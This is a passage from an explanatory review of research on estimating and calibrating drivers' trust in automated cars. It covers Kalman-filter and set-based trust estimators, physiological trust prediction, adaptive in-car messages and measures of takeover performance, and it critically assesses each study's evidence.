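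Avetisyan and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of the car's performance on trust occurred through participants' emotions. Confidence accounted for 47% of the effect, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. These shares come from separate models and may overlap, so they should not be added together.

The figure for confidence is less informative than it looks, because feeling confident and secure in a car is very close to trusting it. That factor combined ratings of feeling "confident", "secure", "happy", "grateful" and "respectful", which people gave right after each drive, along with their trust ratings. Anxiety is more distinct from trust, and there was a little physical evidence for it. Heart rates were higher during the faulty drive, although skin conductance did not differ. The study also used only one video of each kind, so the faulty and smooth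 drives differed in roadworks and remote support as well as in how well the car drove.

### Calibration or overreaction

Drivers' trust fell when the car performed worse, as calibrated trust should. It is much harder to judge whether it fell by the right amount, because no score on a seven-point questionnaire corresponds to a car that is right 70% of the time.

The scoring of the search task is a better standard because it determines how much drivers gained by watching the road. In the 2018 design, the car never missed an obstacle, so watching the road between warnings was wasted effort. But drivers could not know this, and someone who has heard three false warnings out of five has reason to doubt the whole system, so extra watching was not clearly an overreaction.

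Misses gave drivers good reason to watch the road, but the penalty for not watching was small. Zhao and colleagues planned to deduct 5 points each time the emergency brakes came on, down from 25 in the earlier experiments. A driver who ignored the road and ran into all four misses would therefore lose 20 points, or about 80 seconds of searching at the pace of the 2019 drivers. On a real highway, the same misses could be fatal. The right level of trust depends on how serious an error is as well as how often it happens, so a level that suited the simulator could be dangerously high in real traffic.

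Drivers in the simulator also had unusually good information. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people are insensitive to a system's reliability without an accurate description or feedback, especially when its only errors are false alarms. The Michigan drivers encountered ten or twelve events in a single drive and could see after each warning whether it had been right. An ordinary driver might take months to encounter that many, and could keep trusting or distrusting the car based on one or two.

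One objective of the Army-funded project, listed in the Automotive Research Center's *Modeling Bi-Directional Trust in Semi-Autonomy for Improved System Performance*, was to learn how much risk relative to trust leads a driver or a car to take control. Finding such a threshold takes more than two levels of risk. Researchers elsewhere have compared three levels of reliability. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, compared cars that were 93%, 80% and 60% reliable, with both false alarms and misses. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* used levels of 95%, 80% and 70% and also led drivers to start with either too much trust or too little. This design can show whether experience with the car corrects drivers' initial trust, and whether it corrects too much trust faster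 than too little.

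## Estimating trust during the drive and preparing drivers to take over

A car meant to correct its driver's trust has to infer that trust from the driver's behavior. A questionnaire after the drive comes too late, and asking for ratings every minute would interrupt whatever the automation had freed the driver to do. Hebert Azevedo-Sa, then a doctoral student at Michigan, developed a method for this with Robert, Tilbury, Yang and others as part of the Army-funded project.

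### The Michigan trust estimator

The estimator represents trust as a number T from 0 to 100 that changes only at events. An event is a true alarm, a false alarm or a miss. From one event to the next, the model is

T(k+1) = aT(k) + b₁L(k) + b₂F(k) + b₃M(k) + u(k).

L, F and M stand for the three kinds of event. The one that occurred equals 1 and the others equal 0, so each b is the amount by which that kind of event raises or lowers trust. The last term, u, is random variation. A second set of equations links trust to three behaviors between events:

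- focus = c₁T + w₁, where focus is the share of time spent looking at the search screen,
- usage = c₂T + w₂, where usage is the share of time the car is driving,
- score = c₃T + w₃, where score is search points per second.

The w terms are noise. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, combines the two sets. It first predicts trust from the latest event, then corrects the prediction using the driver's behavior. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement.

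Here is one update using focus alone, with numbers invented for illustration. Suppose the estimate is 60 with a variance of 25, and the car then gives a false alarm, which lowers trust by 3 points on average. With a = 1, the prediction is 57. Random variation adds 11 to the variance, for a total of 36. Suppose also that focus, in percent, equals trust on average, with a noise variance of 64. The filter then expects a focus of 57%, but the eye-tracker records 67%. The weight on this surprise is

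36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36,

and the new estimate is

57 + 0.36 × (67 − 57) = 60.6.

The variance falls to about 23. The estimate has risen slightly after a false alarm because the driver kept looking at the search screen.

### How well it worked

The data came from 80 participants, apparently the same people whose reactions to false alarms and misses the group had already compared. After each event, they stopped the car and rated the change in their trust on a five-step scale from "decreased significantly" to "increased significantly". The researchers counted each step as 3 points and worked backward from the trust questionnaire at the end of the drive. For example, a driver who finished at 70 after reporting a significant decrease (two steps) at the last event would have been at 76 before it. The researchers chose the 3-point value themselves, but values between 1 and 3 gave similar results.

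They fitted the model to 76 participants and tested it on the other four, picked at random from the four error conditions. The typical (root-mean-square) error was below 10 points for one of them and below 20 for the other three. Estimates generally improved over the drive, but participant B's estimate had still not caught up with the reported trust after twelve events.

Four people are too few to say how accurate the estimator would be for drivers in general. Its errors are also large compared with the changes in trust it is meant to track. A driver could report a change of at most 6 points at one event, so an estimate that is off by 10 or 20 points can distinguish a confident driver from a wary one but cannot reliably show how a single warning changed a driver's trust. Always guessing the average might do nearly as well for some drivers, and comparing the filter with that guess would show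 how much the filter adds.

Participant B is also an example of how the estimate can go wrong. After the eighth event, a false alarm, B reported less trust but looked at the search screen more, used the automation more and scored better, so the trust estimate rose. The researchers call this counterintuitive, but the experiment's design could explain it. The seventh event was a true alarm, after which B had to steer around an obstacle by hand, and participants were not allowed to search while driving. After the false alarm there was no obstacle to avoid, so all three behaviors could have risen regardless of B's trust in the car.

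This would be a problem for the model, which treats the behaviors as independent of the type of event and of one another. A correct warning should raise trust, but if it forces the driver to spend time driving, it also lowers usage.

The only extra sensor the method needs is an eye-tracker. Participants wore theirs on their heads, but other kinds do not touch the driver. Getting the necessary data is harder, because the car must have the driver's score on the secondary task, which is available for a laboratory search task but not for a phone call. The car must also detect its own errors, including misses. The researchers suggest that the sensors could check an earlier reading as the car gets closer, or that the driver could report a missed obstacle.

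The effects of events on trust may not carry over to other cars either. The Michigan drivers mostly reported more trust after true alarms, each of which led to a takeover. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that takeovers requested by the car temporarily reduced trust. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) built a model from an online study, in which trust was more likely to rise when people left the car in control and tended to stay level or fall when they took over. Perhaps the Michigan drivers counted a correct warning as a success because they knew that the car could not steer around obstacles, while people who expect the car to handle the situation count a takeover as a failure.

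### Changing what the car says

An estimate of trust is useful only if the car can do something with it. The announcement of Azevedo-Sa's dissertation defense, Michigan Robotics' *Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods*, presents estimating trust and influencing it as two halves of one solution to miscalibration. The second half is the subject of Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020), in *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles*. Their system is a feedback loop for Level 3 cars:

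1. It infers trust from the driver's behavior.
2. It checks whether that trust is too low or too high for what the car can do in the current situation.
3. It changes the car's style of communication, encouraging a driver who trusts too little and warning one who trusts too much.

Trust rose among drivers who had trusted the automated driving system too little and fell among those who had trusted it too much. Periods of miscalibrated trust became about 40% shorter on average.

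Of the group's experiments, this one comes closest to testing calibration directly, because lowering unjustified trust counts as a success. The earlier experiments on messages tested mainly for increases in trust. But the 40% figure measures time, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who is slightly too confident on an empty road from one who is looking at a screen as the car approaches an obstacle it cannot avoid.

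The amount of miscalibration measured in a drive also depends on which level of trust the researchers matched to each level of capability. If the estimator that triggers the messages also scores the result, drivers who look up from the search just to obey a stern warning could be scored as trusting the system less.

Azevedo-Sa's dissertation represents trust as the probability that a person or robot will succeed at a given task, which is a step toward a common scale for trust and capability. On such a scale, a driver's trust of 0.9 in a car that succeeds 70% of the time would be too high by 0.2. This narrows the idea of trust, since a probability leaves out the driver's willingness to be vulnerable.

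Messages also take up the driver's attention. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models trust and workload together because a car that explains more may improve trust calibration but overload the driver, which a system that tracks only trust would not detect.

### Estimating trust from the body

Azevedo-Sa and his co-authors had avoided sensors that measure bodily signals such as sweat or brain activity because they considered them too intrusive for a car. Yang did use such sensors, in a study with colleagues at Michigan's Dearborn campus and without Robert. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) recorded heart rate, skin conductance and gaze while people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Each participant met eight hazards or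 warnings. In one group every warning was correct, in another four of the eight were false alarms, and in a third the car missed four hazards. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 on a screen every 25 seconds.

The 59 participants with usable data gave average trust ratings of 8.0 with correct warnings, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. The difference between correct warnings and false alarms was not significant, which fits the Michigan finding that misses damage trust more than false alarms do. Because false alarms had barely affected trust, the researchers left the false-alarm group out of the prediction model.

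They then trained several machine-learning models to predict whether each rating would show trust (5 or above) or distrust (below 5), using the 25 seconds of signals before it. XGBoost performed best, with an F1 score of 89.1%. It builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. F1 combines precision, the share of "trust" predictions that were right, with recall, the share of actual trust ratings that the model identified.

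That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were trust ratings. A program that answered "trust" every time, with no sensors, would have an F1 score of 87.8%. It would be right 78.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the model. The published precision and recall also imply that the model recognized only about 150 of the 484 distrust ratings, or 31%, and those are the ratings that matter for detecting when a driver has lost confidence in the car.

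Ayoub and colleagues also trained the model on equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings. Its accuracy was then 74.8% and its F1 score 75.9%, compared with 50% and 67% for always answering "trust". The model identified about 70% of the distrust ratings in these data, so the signals do seem to contain some information about trust.

The model may be using information about who is driving, though. The ratings came from only about 37 people, roughly 60 each, and the paper describes splitting the data into ten parts for testing without saying whether each person's ratings stayed together. If they did not, the model could learn that a certain resting heart rate belongs to someone who gives low ratings. The best version used seven signals, including maximum heart rate and heart rate variability, which both differ a lot from person to person. Testing the model on drivers whose data was not used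 to train it would show whether it relies on such differences.

### Estimating a range instead of a number

Drivers differ in how they form trust as well as in how their bodies react. *Building Contextualized Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) sorted 70 drivers into three profiles. The Michigan estimator used average parameters for everyone, apart from an allowance for individual bias, and its developers suggested adapting the parameters to each driver.

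In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) of Purdue University fit a separate model to each person and track trust, perceived risk and workload simultaneously. They object to the Kalman filter mainly because it assumes that noise follows a bell-shaped distribution, and one driver doesn't provide enough data to establish that. Their method assumes only that the noise stays within certain limits, so it produces a range of possible values but does not identify the most likely one.

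Each observation narrows the range. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model allows trust between 0.50 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver leaves the car in control, which this person does only when trust is at least 0.60, so the range becomes 0.60 to 0.80. At a red light the driver reports trust of 0.65, which the method treats as anything from 0.55 to 0.75, so the range becomes 0.60 to 0.75. If the driver had reported a value that left no overlap, the model would have to be wrong, and the computer would refit it using all the data so far. This is an advantage over a basic Kalman filter, which would settle on an estimate between the conflicting values.

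Twenty people drove a simulated Level 3 car past construction zones and could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The first part of each drive was used to fit the model and the rest to test it. Excluding three people who never changed their reliance in the first part and two who crashed left 15, though the published results list only 14. For 11 of those 14, the estimated trust range overlapped at least 75% of their later reports.

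The percentages (50, 67, 75, 80 and 100) suggest that each person gave only a handful of reports in the test, so 75% probably means three out of four. A wide range is also easier to hit. Two of the four drivers with perfect scores had ranges covering more than a third of all possible states. Another had a range covering only 0.4% of them that still overlapped every report, which is a much stronger result. For driver P04, the model failed twice, first on perceived risk and then on both risk and trust, and after refitting it produced only wider ranges.

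Jeevanandam and Jain also used the estimates to forecast whether the driver would be relying on the car 15 to 60 seconds later. They compared their method with a particle filter, which tracks a thousand weighted guesses about the driver's state, and with a model that did not use new observations. The scores below are the average probability that a forecast ranks a moment of reliance above a moment of manual driving, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

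| Seconds ahead | No new observations | Particle filter | Set-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The set-based method had the best average score at every interval, but the standard deviation between drivers was at least 0.20, and the particle filter had a slightly higher median at 15 seconds. The forecasts also use the positions of upcoming construction zones, which a real car would need to get from a map or its sensors.

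Forecasting reliance is a more modest goal than measuring trust, and easier to check, because anyone can see whether the driver has switched the automation off. A forecast may be enough for a car to prepare for a takeover. It doesn't show whether the reliance is justified, and this experiment could provide little evidence about that because the car made no errors on the route. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet used their estimates to change what a car does, although Azevedo-Sa et al. had already tried this with their own estimates in 2020.

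### Readiness to take over

A driver whose trust is well placed can still take over badly. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, a simulator study with 20 participants, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues found that drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over to return to their normal driving performance, so having hands on the wheel is a poor sign of readiness. In the 2019 Michigan experiment, stopped vehicles came into view only 14 seconds ahead. If recovery took as long there, drivers had to steer around the vehicles before they were driving normally again.

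Yang, Zhou, Tilbury, Robert and Molnar have developed a separate research program on preparing drivers to take over. According to the Automotive Research Center, the Army-funded project had the related aim of predicting when the car should hand over or take control, and of modeling how much the driver and the car trust each other. In 2023 the group completed a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety on measuring and predicting drivers' readiness and supporting them through the transition.

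Takeovers are hard to measure because speed and quality can conflict. A driver who grabs the wheel at once may swerve, but waiting to steer smoothly may mean acting too late. In 2024 the group examined whether the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths are, could serve as a single measure of takeover performance, and trained machine-learning models to predict performance on that basis. If a person and a dog each walk along one of the paths, at any pace but never backward, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish.

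For a takeover, the two paths could be the driver's and a model lane change. If the driver overshoots the model path by 1.5 meters at one point, the distance is at least 1.5 meters, however well the rest of the maneuver went. An average deviation could hide such a swerve. The basic definition does not account for pace, so a driver who follows the right path much too fast gets a perfect score unless time is included as part of the path. The result also depends on who chooses the model path. Han and colleagues, including Robert, published a systematic review of takeover metrics in 2025, which suggests that researchers were still looking for a standard measure.

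This research is about drivers' readiness and performance, so it does not show how trust affects takeovers. Ayoub and colleagues measured trust throughout a series of takeovers, but their aim was to predict trust rather than the quality of the driving that followed. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, using simulator experiments on takeovers in conditionally automated cars.

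### From estimating trust to estimating awareness

More recently, Robert and Tilbury have worked with Ali on estimating situational awareness in human–robot teams, which, like trust, cannot be observed directly. They estimate the person's awareness and adapt the robot's communication accordingly. In 2025 they reported that this adaptive communication improved team performance. In a 2026 article, they and two co-authors found that communication and shared mental models (a common understanding of the task and each teammate's part in it) improved the team's situational awareness and performance.

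A robot's estimate of a person's awareness can usually be checked against a fact, such as whether the person has noticed a blocked route. It is also easier to act on than an estimate of trust, because the robot can supply the missing information, whereas a low trust score does not show what the person needs to hear. A car could use the same approach before a takeover by telling the driver about a vehicle in the next lane only if the driver had not looked that way. The approach would need its own test in a driving simulator, because drivers can look at something without noticing it and, unlike most people working with robots, may be seconds away from a collision.
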